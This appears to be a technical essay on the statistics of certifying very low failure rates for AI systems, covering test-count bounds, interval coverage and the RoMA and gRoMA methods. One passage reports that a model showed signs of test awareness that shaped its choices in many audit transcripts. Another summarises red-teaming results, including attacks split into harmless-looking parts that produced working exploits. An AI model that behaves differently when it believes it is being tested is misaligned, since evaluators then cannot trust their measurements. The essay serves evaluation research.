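The exact requirement grows as 1/p because a system with failure rate p fails about once in every 1/p uses, so a few times that many tests without a failure are unlikely to be luck. Hoeffding's requirement grows as 1/p² because the inequality uses no information about the variance. It therefore has to hold even when a single pass-or-fail result has the largest possible variance, ¼, as it does for a system that fails half the time. The noise in the measured failure rate is then about 1/(2√n), and getting it below p takes on the order of 1/p² tests.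 The true variance is p(1 − p), which is close to p when failures are rare, so the noise is actually about √(p/n) and on the order of 1/p tests are enough.

Hoeffding's inequality is still useful for averages of quantities that can take any value between 0 and 1. Levy and Perl use it in gRoMA, which extends RoMA from single inputs to a whole category by running RoMA on randomly drawn inputs and averaging the results. The inequality bounds the error in that average. With 10,000 inputs, the margin at 95% confidence is 1.2 percentage points, far too wide for the 10⁻⁹ figure in their braking example. The margin also covers only the error from sampling inputs. Each RoMA result still comes from a fitted normal curve, and averaging does not remove an error that all the results share.

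Requiring zero failures can also reject good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the limit, would have a 37% chance of failing at least once in 4.6 billion tests. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system would need a failure rate about 90 times lower than the limit. A developer can reduce the risk of rejecting a good system by deciding in advance to allow a few failures and running more tests.

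### What can break the certificate

A heavy-tailed score does not invalidate a limit based on pass-or-fail results. The Chernoff method cannot bound the score itself, because the score's moment generating function is infinite for every t > 0. But a pass-or-fail result is always 0 or 1, so its moment generating function, 1 − p + p·exp(t), where p is the failure probability, is finite for every t. If failure begins at a score of 100, then a score of 101 and a score of a million each count as one failure. The limit of 3 × 10⁻⁴ from 10,000 tests without a failure therefore also holds in the earlier example of the rare phrase, where the fitted curve's figure was far too low. This limit covers only how often the system fails. If the harm per failure is heavy-tailed, the expected loss may be large even when the failure rate is low.

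Dependence between tests can cause much larger errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a test of influence operations with 16 scenarios, each used for 10 conversations. If all 160 conversations passed and were independent, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be 1.9%. If the ten conversations in each scenario always passed or failed together, there would be only 16 independent results, and the limit would be 17%. The correct limit would normally lie between the two. Repeated answers to the same prompt can be dependent in the same way. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions that come in groups, and found that even the standard correction for grouping gave intervals with the wrong coverage when there was little data.

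Dependence over time can be even worse. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which the chance of failure depends on whether the previous use failed. Its example is an autonomous car that makes a series of mistakes after a sudden change in driving conditions. Suppose a system fails on 1% of uses, but its failures come in unbroken runs that last 10,000 uses on average. It would pass 10,000 consecutive tests about 98% of the time, because the tests would probably fall between two runs of failures. If failures were independent, the chance would be about 10⁻⁴⁴. Spreading the tests over separate sessions and dates helps, unless whatever causes the runs lasts for the whole test period.

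Even independent tests can certify a limit on the failure rate only for the distribution from which the evaluator drew them. If 1% of real use is of a kind the tests never include, 10,000 clean tests can't rule out that the system fails every time on that 1%. The limit on the failure rate in real use is then about 1.03%, and more tests from the same distribution can't bring it below 1%.

A model that recognises tests creates a similar gap even if the prompts look realistic. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's reviewers found internal signs of test awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the behavioural audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, nobody can convert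 a failure rate measured in tests into a deployment rate.

The limit also depends on how many failures the judge catches. If it catches a share s of the failures, whatever their type, the tests limit s × p, so the limit on p is the usual one divided by s. A judge that catches half the failures therefore raises the limit from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 6 × 10⁻⁴. But if the judge never recognises one type of failure, the tests put no limit on the rate of that type. False alarms become a practical problem in very large tests. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in a million would produce about 4,600 false alarms in 4.6 billion tests, and people would have to check every one before concluding that the tests found no failures.

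### The older argument against testing

Software engineers had this debate long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. At that rate, one copy on test would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1,141,550 years, before failing. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

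They also considered fixing each bug as tests expose it and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive input. If an input arrives only once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. They set this case aside because a flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second. Chatbots have some of the same advantage, because a limit on failures per use does not get stricter as use becomes more frequent, and copies of a model can be tested in parallel. A thousand copies that each finish one test a second would complete 4.6 billion tests in 53 days,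 though this would be expensive.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very large simulated tests feasible. They argue that the main source of doubt is then the test equipment and the oracle, the software engineering term for whatever judges the test results. They also reject the fixed limits of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ that other writers had attributed to them, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

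Aviation engineers can multiply the failure rates of redundant hardware parts to estimate how often they all fail together, but the same calculation is risky for software. Butler and Finelli consider separately written programs that vote on each decision and each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If the programs failed independently, they would fail together roughly 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour. The real rate could be 10⁻⁷, and a hundred years of testing would probably still not show one joint failure. They cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than they would expect from independent programs. Inputs that are hard for one programmer tend to be hard for others. Checking independence at the required level takes as much testing as checking the whole system directly.

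Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. The evaluator starts with a degree of belief in each possible failure rate (the prior) and updates it on the test results. An evaluator who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees t hours without failure should give even odds on another t hours without failure. The same evaluator would need to see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds on a billion more.

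### Adding what the evaluator already knows

Fewer tests may be enough when evaluators already know something about the system, as they always do to some degree. The developers may have a good record, earlier versions may have worked well, and engineers may have analysed the design. The Bayesian approach includes this evidence in the prior.

Littlewood and Strigini accept the principle but show that it helps little at extreme reliability. In their model, an evaluator who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only a thousand, must start with even odds of 999,000 hours under a simple choice of prior. A good track record only weakly supports such a belief. If a development method has met its target on all ten of its previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, their formula gives a 1 in 12 chance that it will miss the target on the next one, even assuming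 the new system resembles the old ones.

Later work by Salako and Zhao requires only a partial belief instead of a complete prior, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁵. Their method considers every prior that fits this belief and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives after the tests. This can help a lot when the target is modest. For example, an evaluator with that 90% belief might want to show that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁴, and see no failures in 10,000 independent tests. The least favourable prior puts 90% of the belief at 10⁻⁵ and 10% just above 10⁻⁴. With this prior, the tests raise confidence in the 10⁻⁴ limit from 90% to about 96%. Without the prior belief, the same tests would support that limit at only 63% confidence. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 96% is a degree of belief that depends on the initial 90%, while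 the 63% is a confidence level that doesn't depend on any prior belief.

Suppose the evaluator uses the same method for a limit of one in a billion (10⁻⁹), starting 90% confident that the rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰. After 10,000 clean tests, the confidence is still 90% to five significant figures, so nearly all the support for the claim would come from the original belief. Reaching 99% confidence takes about 2.7 billion clean tests, compared with 4.6 billion without the prior.

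Doubts about whether the tests are independent weaken the reply further. Salako and Zhao found that, without enough confidence at the start, a growing record of tests without failure can eventually reduce confidence in the system. A highly reliable system would produce a very long run of passes, but so would a less reliable one whose failures came in rare, long runs. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between tests can lead to seriously misplaced confidence.

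Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the worst-case search to the chance that the software gets through its next m uses without failing. The evaluator can divide the possible failure rates into any number of ranges and give a probability for each. They stress that the caution is relative, because the worst prior for this prediction may not be the worst for an upper limit on the failure rate. An evaluator therefore can't use one pessimistic prior for every claim.

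Another response is to rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper cites British nuclear guidance under which engineers could never assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software and had to use separate systems to provide the rest of the safety. Certifying a limit of 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence takes only about 46,000 tests without a failure.

### What a 2026 system card certifies

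Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports some tests with many failures and others with none. On single harmful requests, without a system prompt or the extra safeguards used in production, the model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time, with a margin of 0.73 percentage points. The failure rate is therefore about 5%. An ordinary bell-curve margin works well enough if there are many failures and the prompts are independent.

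The child safety results show two problems with that formula. For single harmful requests, the card reports a harmless rate of 99.90% for Fable 5.1 with a margin of 0.15 points, which puts the top of the range above 100%. For the earlier Claude Opus 5, it reports a rate of 100% with no margin. Bowyer and colleagues warn about both problems. A Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the failure rate would be positive in each case.

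The outside firm 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 automated and manual cybersecurity prompts against Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on, and got no output that an attacker could turn into a weapon. If the prompts were independent draws from a stated distribution of attacks, 6,700 tests without a failure would certify a failure rate below 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ (about one in 2,200) at 95% confidence, or below 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence.

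That is probably too optimistic, because red-teamers, the people who look for ways to make a model misbehave, tend to try variations on an idea. If the prompts came in groups of ten that passed or failed together, there would be only 670 independent tests and the 95% limit would be 0.45%. The limit also applies only to attacks like those 10a Labs tried, not to the mix of requests that Fable 5.1 receives from the public.

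Another firm, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to seek information on 100 harmful queries and 100 dual-use queries, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. The attacker got useful information on none of the harmful queries and two of the dual-use ones. The 95% upper limits are 3.0% and 6.2%, again assuming independence.

In a further exercise, testers broke attacks into harmless-looking parts and never showed Fable 5.1 the overall goal. Four of ten sessions ended with a working exploit, though a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps each time, and Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well on their own. If the certificate's definition of failure covers those four sessions, and the 6,700 prompts included no attacks of this kind, the clean record puts no limit on how often such attacks succeed.

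## Does averaging many tests make the far tail normal?

Counting failures gives an exact limit without a normal curve, but many evaluation reports still use a normal curve for their error bars. They rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normal even if the individual results are not. This approximation works well near the middle of the distribution when there are plenty of failures, but not in the far tail. With a 1% failure rate and 1,000 tests, the normal curve understates the chance of 30 or more failures by a factor of about 700.

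### What the central limit theorem covers

Take n independent results from one distribution with mean μ and a finite standard deviation σ. Their total has mean nμ and standard deviation σ√n. Let Zₙ be the number of standard deviations by which the total exceeds its mean:

Zₙ = (total − nμ)/(σ√n)

For any fixed x, the probability that Zₙ exceeds x approaches Q(x) as n grows. The same is true of the average, because it is the total divided by n.

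Collecting more scores doesn't make the distribution of individual scores more normal. A skewed distribution is still skewed after ten million draws, so a large test set is no reason to think a bell curve fits the scores.

The theorem also covers only the absolute error, but the relative error matters more for rare failures. If the true tail probability is 10⁻⁶ and the normal approximation gives 10⁻⁹, the absolute error is less than one in a million, but the true probability is a thousand times larger than the approximation.

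### The Berry-Esseen bound

The theorem doesn't give the size of the error after a particular number of tests. Andrew Berry and Carl-Gustav Esseen independently found a bound on it in the early 1940s. For every x,

|P(Zₙ ≤ x) − (1 − Q(x))| ≤ Cβ/√n

Here β is the average of |X − μ|³ divided by σ³, where X is a single result, and C is a constant that works for every distribution. *On a bound of the absolute constant in the Berry–Esseen inequality* (Zolotukhin, Nagaev and Chebotarev, 2018) gives β for pass-or-fail results as (p² + (1 − p)²)/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the failure rate. The best value of C known to work for every n is 0.469.

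For a failure rate of 10⁻⁴, β is almost exactly 100. After 10,000 tests, √n is also 100, so the Berry-Esseen bound on the error is about 0.47. If the normal curve gives a tail probability of 10⁻⁹, the bound guarantees only that the true probability is below about 0.47.

A better constant barely improves the bound. Esseen showed that C can't be lower than 0.4097. *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True* (He and Cheng, 2026) proves that 0.4097 is enough for all sufficiently large n, but the proof needs n to be at least about 2·exp(10¹⁷), a number with some 40 quadrillion digits. For pass-or-fail results, J. Schulz had already proved in 2016 that 0.4097 works for every n, which reduces the bound in the example from 0.47 to 0.41.

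The actual error is smaller than the bound but still large. With one failure expected in 10,000 tests, the chance of at most one failure is 74%, while the normal curve gives 50%.

For rare failures, β is close to 1/√p, so the bound is about 0.41/√(np), which depends on the expected number of failures, np, and not on the number of tests alone. Lowering the bound to 10⁻⁹ would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ expected failures. Some versions of the bound shrink with distance from the mean in proportion to 1/(1 + x³), but they have a larger constant, about 30. At x = 6, this gives 0.14 for the same 10,000 tests, which is over 100 million times Q(6).

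### Thirty failures in 1,000 tests

The exact probability of each failure count can be calculated, which shows how far off the normal curve is. Suppose a system fails 1% of the time and an evaluator runs 1,000 independent tests. The expected number of failures is 10, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or 3.15. Thirty failures is 6.4 standard deviations above the mean.

The binomial probabilities of 30 to 1,000 failures add up to 2.1 × 10⁻⁷. Because the count moves in whole numbers, the usual practice is to start the normal tail half a failure lower, at 29.5, which gives 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. Starting at 30 gives 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is even less accurate.

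| Failures, at least | Exact chance | Normal curve | Exact ÷ normal | Chernoff bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.207 | 0.213 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| 15 | 0.082 | 0.076 | 1.08 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.0033 | 0.0013 | 2.6 | 0.020 |
| 25 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 21 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 30 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 720 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

The Chernoff column uses the relative-entropy formula, exp(−n·D(a‖p)), with a = 0.03 and p = 0.01 in the last row. The formula bounds the chance of too many failures as well as too few. At 30 failures it gives a valid upper bound, about nine times the exact chance. The Chernoff bound for a normal variable, exp(−x²/2), gives 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ here, about 120 times below the exact chance. The normal bound fails because the count's moment generating function is larger than that of a normal variable with the same standard deviation.

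Errors of this size matter when someone repeats a test many times. Suppose a developer runs a batch of 1,000 tests on every new build and raises an alarm at 30 failures. For a system that fails 1% of the time, the normal curve gives one false alarm in about 3.5 billion batches, but the true rate is one in about 4.9 million.

Below the mean, the normal curve instead gives too large a probability. The chance of no failures in these 1,000 tests is 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, but the normal curve gives 1.3 × 10⁻³, about 29 times as large. The number of failures can't fall below zero but can rise far above the mean, so its distribution is lopsided.

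### How far out the normal tail is accurate

*Cramér-type moderate deviation of normal approximation for unbounded exchangeable pairs* (2019) contrasts Berry-Esseen bounds, which limit the absolute error of the normal approximation, with moderate-deviation results, which describe the ratio of the true tail to the normal tail. The first result of this kind is in Cramér's 1938 paper *On a new limit theorem in probability theory*, which Hugo Touchette translated into English in 2018. Cramér worked on insurance, where the total of many claims is approximately normal but a company also needs to know the chance of an unusually large total.

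Cramér proved that, when x is at most of the order of n^(1/6), the ratio is approximately

P(Zₙ > x)/Q(x) ≈ exp(s·x³/(6√n))

where s is the skewness, the average of (X − μ)³ divided by σ³. Averaging reduces the effect of skewness in proportion to 1/√n, but moving outwards increases it in proportion to x³. The ratio approaches 1 only if x³ is small beside √n, or equivalently if x is small beside n^(1/6). If x grows faster than that and the skewness is positive, the ratio goes to infinity.

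For x = 6, n^(1/6) reaches 6 at 46,656 tests, but with a failure rate of 1%, where the skewness is 9.8, the true tail at six standard deviations is still about four times the normal tail. It takes about 14 million tests to bring the two within 10% of each other. With a failure rate of 10⁻⁴, it takes about 1.4 billion. In both cases, the evaluator would expect about 140,000 failures.

With only 1,000 tests, n^(1/6) is about 3.2, so 6.4 standard deviations is too far out even for Cramér's correction. The formula gives a ratio of about 600,000, but the true ratio, without the half-failure adjustment, is about 2,000.

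The n^(1/6) limit can be relaxed for symmetric results. *Absolute deviations of the binomial about a prescribed centre* (2026) notes that for pass-or-fail tests the range extends to n^(1/4) if the failure rate is exactly one half, because the skewness is zero. When failures are rare, the results are strongly skewed, so this wider range does not apply.

Cramér also assumed that the moment generating function of a single result X is finite near zero. *Cramér-type Moderate Deviation Theorems for Nonnormal Approximation* (2018) gives a weaker condition, that √|X| has a finite moment generating function. It also states that the n^(1/6) range can't be improved in general. Pass-or-fail results always meet both conditions. Heavy-tailed quantities may not, and one extreme value can dominate their sum.

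Cramér's method also shows how to use the normal curve correctly in the tail. Instead of asking how often a system with a 1% failure rate fails 30 times, start with a system that fails 3% of the time. For that system, 30 failures is the average, so the normal curve is accurate there and gives a probability of 0.074 for exactly 30. To convert this to the 1% system, multiply by the ratio of the two systems' probabilities for the same sequence of 30 failures and 970 passes. That ratio is exp(−n·D(0.03‖0.01)), or 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, which is the Chernoff bound. Each further failure multiplies the ratio by 0.327. Summing over 30 or more failures, and treating the 3% system's probabilities as roughly constant over the few counts that matter, gives

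1.9 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.074/(1 − 0.327) ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻⁷

This is within 3% of the exact chance. The calculation still requires the distribution of a single result, which is known for pass-or-fail tests once p is fixed but usually unknown for a model's scores.

### Error bars in language-model evaluations

The usual 95% error bar, known as the Wald interval, is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where p̂ is the measured failure rate. If no test fails, the interval has zero width, whether the evaluator ran ten tests or ten million.

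Bowyer and colleagues found in a simulation that nominal 95% Wald intervals had 92.5% coverage with 100 questions. They drew 100 true success rates evenly from 0 to 1 and simulated 200 evaluations for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000. They repeated this with five random seeds. For every evaluation, they calculated intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%. The Wald intervals had even lower coverage with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by resampling the observed answers to imitate new evaluations, also had coverage below their nominal level.

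*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found larger failures. It used 12 true pass rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 simulated datasets in each setting. The 95% Wald interval contained the true rate 69% of the time with 15 questions and 91% with 100. In the worst setting, it did so only 17% of the time. Part of the reason is that the interval has zero width when there are no passes, which has a 74% chance of happening with 15 questions and a true pass rate of 2%.

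Neither study tested failure rates near one in 10,000. Bowyer and colleagues spread their true rates evenly, so only about 1% fall below 0.01, and rare failures hardly affect their averages. When the true rate is one in 10,000, a Wald interval from 10,000 tests contains it only 63% of the time. In nearly all the other cases, no failures occur and the interval shrinks to the single point zero.

### The alternatives

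Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval and a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every candidate rate p for which the measured rate is within 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n) of p, so the standard deviation is calculated from p instead of from the measured rate. If no test fails, the upper end is 3.84/(n + 3.84). In *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors in model-written Markdown, two small models made none of one type of error. The paper reports 0.0% with a Wilson interval up to 2.1%, which corresponds to about 180 tests.

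In Arawjo's simulations, the 95% Wilson interval contained the true rate 95% of the time on average and 91% in the worst setting. The Clopper-Pearson interval contained it 98% of the time on average and never less than 95%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends Wilson intervals for AI agents that operate computers, even with only three runs per task. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that coverage was usually close to 95% but fell as low as 89% with 11 tests.

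With very rare failures, Wilson coverage can drop further, to about 84% when the expected number of failures is just under 0.18. The interval misses because one failure is enough to push it above the true rate, an error that would not lead anyone to certify an unsafe system. The Wilson limit also becomes too cautious at high confidence levels. After n tests with no failures, its one-sided 99.9% limit is about 9.5/n, compared with the exact 6.9/n, because the normal curve overstates the chance of seeing no failures.

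The Bayesian interval uses a prior in which every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Its upper limit after n tests equals the exact (Clopper-Pearson) limit with one extra passed test, so the choice between them makes almost no difference to a rare-failure certificate. After 10,000 tests with no failures, both give a 95% upper limit of about 3 × 10⁻⁴ on the failure rate.

Bayesian methods have a bigger advantage when questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. Bowyer and colleagues tried several methods on grouped questions, and only a Bayesian model that included the grouping had the right coverage at every sample size. Their advice on comparing two models over the same questions is less well supported, because Arawjo found that an older formula, the Bonett-Price interval, had better worst-case coverage than their Bayesian method (92% against 89%) and was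 much faster to compute.

### Where the normal curve is good enough

Bowyer and colleagues consider the Wald interval adequate for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but decline to name a cutoff. For rare failures, the expected number of failures is a better guide to whether the interval is adequate than the number of tests. The table shows how the 95% Wald interval performs when the failure rate is low.

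| Expected failures | Interval contains the true rate | Whole interval is too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 37% |
| 10 | 93% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 94.5% | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 2.7% |

The last column, which should be 2.5%, matters most for a certificate because an interval that is too low makes the system look safer than it is. With 100 expected failures, the error is small enough for an ordinary progress report, and with 1,000 it is negligible. These figures apply to 95% intervals, which use the normal curve only out to about two standard deviations, so they are not evidence that the tail is normal at six.

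A system that fails 5% of the time is expected to fail 1,000 times in 20,000 tests, but one that fails once in a million uses would need a billion tests to reach the same expected count. Software computes the exact limit on the failure rate just as easily, so an evaluator certifying a low rate gains little from approximating the failure count with a normal distribution.

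## Can a bell curve fitted to model scores certify failures nobody has seen?

Certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by counting failures takes billions of tests. RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) uses about a thousand, because it fits a normal curve to the model's scores and estimates the failure rate from the curve's tail. Its estimates came close to the exact answer wherever researchers could calculate one, but the failure rates in those cases were all above 5%. An estimate of one in a billion depends on a part of the tail so extreme that a sample of a thousand scores would almost never include any from it.

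### How RoMA works

*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) applies the method to image classifiers, networks that assign each picture a label such as "cat" or "truck". The network gives every possible label a confidence score, and the scores for one picture add up to 1. These scores are unrelated to the confidence level of a certificate. RoMA estimates how often a small random change to a picture makes the network confidently choose a different label. The random changes represent accidents such as a scratched lens or a disrupted signal, not deliberate attacks.

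For one picture, the steps are:

1. Make n copies and change each one at random, keeping every change below a maximum size.
2. Run the copies through the network. For each copy, record the highest confidence in any wrong label, meaning any label other than the one the network gave the original picture.
3. Test whether these n scores look normal. If they don't, apply a Box-Cox transformation, which stretches or squeezes the scale, and test again. If the scores fail a second time, stop without an answer.
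4. Calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores, and the distance to the failure threshold T, z = (T − μ)/σ. The estimated failure rate is Q(z).

When the changes to a picture are small, a network responds almost linearly, so the shift in a score is roughly a sum of many small effects, one for each colour value. The central limit theorem then suggests a nearly normal shape around the middle of the distribution, but the network may respond quite differently to an unusual combination of changes.

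### The published example

Levy and Katz took one picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and made 10,000 randomly changed copies. The scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059, and passed the test for normality. With a failure threshold of 0.6, the paper gives

z = (0.6 − 0.499)/0.059 = 1.741

The share of a normal curve below 1.741 is 95.91%, which the paper reports as the robustness score. The remaining 4.1% is the estimated failure rate.

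The division actually gives 1.712, which corresponds to a robustness score of 95.65% and a failure rate of 4.3%. Rounding of the mean and standard deviation can't explain the whole difference. This 1.7% error in z hardly matters here, but at six standard deviations it would change the failure rate by a factor of 1.8.

Counting the failures would have been enough for this picture, without the normal curve. At a failure rate of 4.1%, about 410 of the 10,000 copies would score above 0.6, and that count would give the rate to within about 0.4 percentage points.

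The choice of threshold has a much larger effect. The scores for all labels add up to 1, so if a wrong label scores above 0.5, the network has chosen it. By the same fitted curve, that happens for about 49% of the copies. Levy and Katz count only the 4.1% above 0.6 as failures, because they expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator when its confidence is low. A certificate that uses this definition of failure therefore also depends on the warning working.

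### When the scores are not normal

Only 1,282 of the 10,000 pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set gave normal scores without a transformation. For the rest, RoMA replaces each score x with

y = (x^λ − 1)/λ, or y = ln x if λ = 0

Setting λ to 1 doesn't change the distribution's shape. Smaller values bring the high scores closer to the rest, which helps if the distribution has a long right tail. The evaluator uses software to find the λ that makes the scores look most normal, and then has to transform the failure threshold in the same way.

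In the paper's example, λ is 0.534 and the transformed scores have a mean of −0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.092. The threshold of 0.6 becomes −0.447, about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated failure rate is about one in 10,000. Levy and Katz again used 10,000 copies, so they could expect about one failure and could check the curve against their data only to about this point.

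With the transformation available and 1,000 copies per picture, RoMA produced an answer for 90.48% of the pictures in 37 minutes. In another experiment, which varied the maximum size of the changes, it produced an answer 82% of the time. The average failure rate ranged from 0.6% for trucks to 2.9% for cats. These rates can help engineers see which categories need more training. Levy and Katz suggest that engineers could also require a higher robustness score for some categories, such as stop signs, than for others, such as parking signs.

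The other 952 pictures got no score. Some may have failed the normality test only by chance, because Levy and Katz used a strict setting that rejects about 15% of truly normal samples on a first try. Others may have failed because the network responds to them irregularly, which could also make them more dangerous. In that case, an average over the scored pictures could be too optimistic.

### From one picture to a whole category

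A regulator needs to know how robust a network is on more than one picture. In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) run RoMA on a sample of pictures from one category and average the results. They tested a network with about 800,000 parameters on 100 pictures from each CIFAR-10 category. The test took less than 21 minutes per category, and average robustness scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes.

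Because the researchers were interested in aviation, they based the airplane figure only on pictures of one airliner, the Airbus A320-200, which also appears in the network's training data. The figure is therefore of little use for predicting how the network handles a biplane or a fighter jet.

They used Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error in the average, and report that the chance of an error above five percentage points is less than 0.16% for ships and lower for every other category. The inequality holds for any distribution, but only if the evaluator knows the range of the values. Robustness scores can range from 0 to 1, so with 100 pictures the inequality guarantees only that the chance of overstating robustness by five points or more is at most 61%.

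Levy and colleagues got their much smaller figures by setting the range to five standard deviations on either side of the average, which they justified by assuming a normal distribution. Without that assumption, the margin at 95% confidence would be about 12 percentage points. Even if we accept the five-point margin, the upper limit on the airplane failure rate is about 5.1%, or 50 million times the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹.

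### The proposed certificate

Levy and Perl propose using both tools to certify AI systems for regulators. In their automatic braking example, the permitted failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is a budget that the regulator divides among several hazards, such as glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise in the sensor:

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ ≤ 10⁻⁹

Here each p is the failure rate under one hazard, and each w is the share of driving time in which that hazard occurs. If a scratched lens were the only hazard and occurred 1% of the time, the system could fail at a rate of up to 10⁻⁷ during that time.

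The developer would then run gRoMA on pictures of pedestrians under each hazard, add an error margin from Hoeffding's inequality, and pass the system if the resulting upper bound is within the limit. Levy and Perl describe the example as a proof of concept. They give no measurements from a braking system and say that testing a real deployed system is a priority for future work.

As written, the procedure could not practically certify a system at 10⁻⁹, because shrinking Hoeffding's margin alone to that size would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures. A regulator could drop the margin and accept the average of the fitted failure rates, but the certificate would then depend entirely on the normal curves, and the average would be a best estimate with no stated confidence level.

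Another problem is that gRoMA only uses pictures the network classifies correctly before any changes. The network in the gRoMA experiment classified 93.7% of its test pictures correctly, so the method would leave out about 6%. A braking system that failed to recognise one pedestrian in 20 on a clear day with a clean lens could, in principle, still get the certificate. The certificate gives a useful limit on failures caused by noise, but not on how often the car fails to brake.

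### How the estimates compare with exact answers

Levy and Perl's main evidence for RoMA's accuracy is a comparison with an algorithm called Exact Count. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues developed it in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) to measure what share of a network's possible inputs lead to a violation of a safety rule. It uses a verifier, a program that can prove whether a region of inputs contains any violation. If a region contains both safe and unsafe inputs, the algorithm cuts it in half and checks each half. Once every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, adding up the sizes of the unsafe pieces gives the exact failure rate. The number of pieces can grow extremely fast, so the algorithm works only for small networks.

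The researchers who compared the two methods tested them on small artificial networks and on a language model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. The language model has 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They replaced single characters to imitate typing errors, and there were few enough possible replacements to try them all and calculate the exact failure rate.

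| System | Exact failure rate | RoMA estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, best version | 5.39% | 5.56% |
| Language model, final version | 6.16% | 6.06% |
| Network with 5 inputs | 10.60% | 9.64% |
| Network with 2 inputs | 20.88% | 20.76% |
| Network with 5 inputs | 50.33% | 50.48% |
| Network with 2 inputs | 55.44% | 54.44% |
| Network with 2 inputs | 68.20% | 67.94% |
| Network with 5 inputs | 95.35% | 95.41% |

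Every estimate is within one percentage point of the exact rate. That is good accuracy for failure rates like these, but one percentage point is ten million times a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. For the artificial network that failed least often, RoMA's estimate was about 9% below the exact rate.

The language-model results also show why this agreement is weak evidence about rare failures. When the researchers changed the numbers that represent each word instead of changing its characters, the scores looked normal for 81.60% of sentences in the best version of the model and 75.07% in the final version. With typing errors, the scores did not look normal even after a Box-Cox transformation, yet the estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the exact rates.

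Levy and Perl find this encouraging, though they accept that the formal guarantee no longer applies. A simpler explanation is that a failure rate of about 5% hardly depends on the shape of the tail. The logistic distribution, for example, is also bell-shaped, but its tail falls more slowly. At 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, the normal tail is 5.0% and the logistic tail is 4.8%. At six standard deviations, the normal tail is 10⁻⁹ and the logistic tail is 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, about 19,000 times larger. An evaluator therefore can't use a comparison at 5% to choose between the two distributions at 10⁻⁹.

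The comparison also included five networks of 300 neurons each from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Exact Count did not finish within 24 hours on any of them, although Levy and Perl name them as an example of systems small enough for an exact count. So there was no exact failure rate to compare with RoMA's estimates of 0.8% to 2.8%.

Marzari and colleagues give 99% confidence intervals for the same networks, and RoMA's estimates all fall inside them. This only weakly supports the estimates, because the intervals are wide. For one network, the interval runs from 0.45% to 5.01%, and RoMA's estimate is 0.82%.

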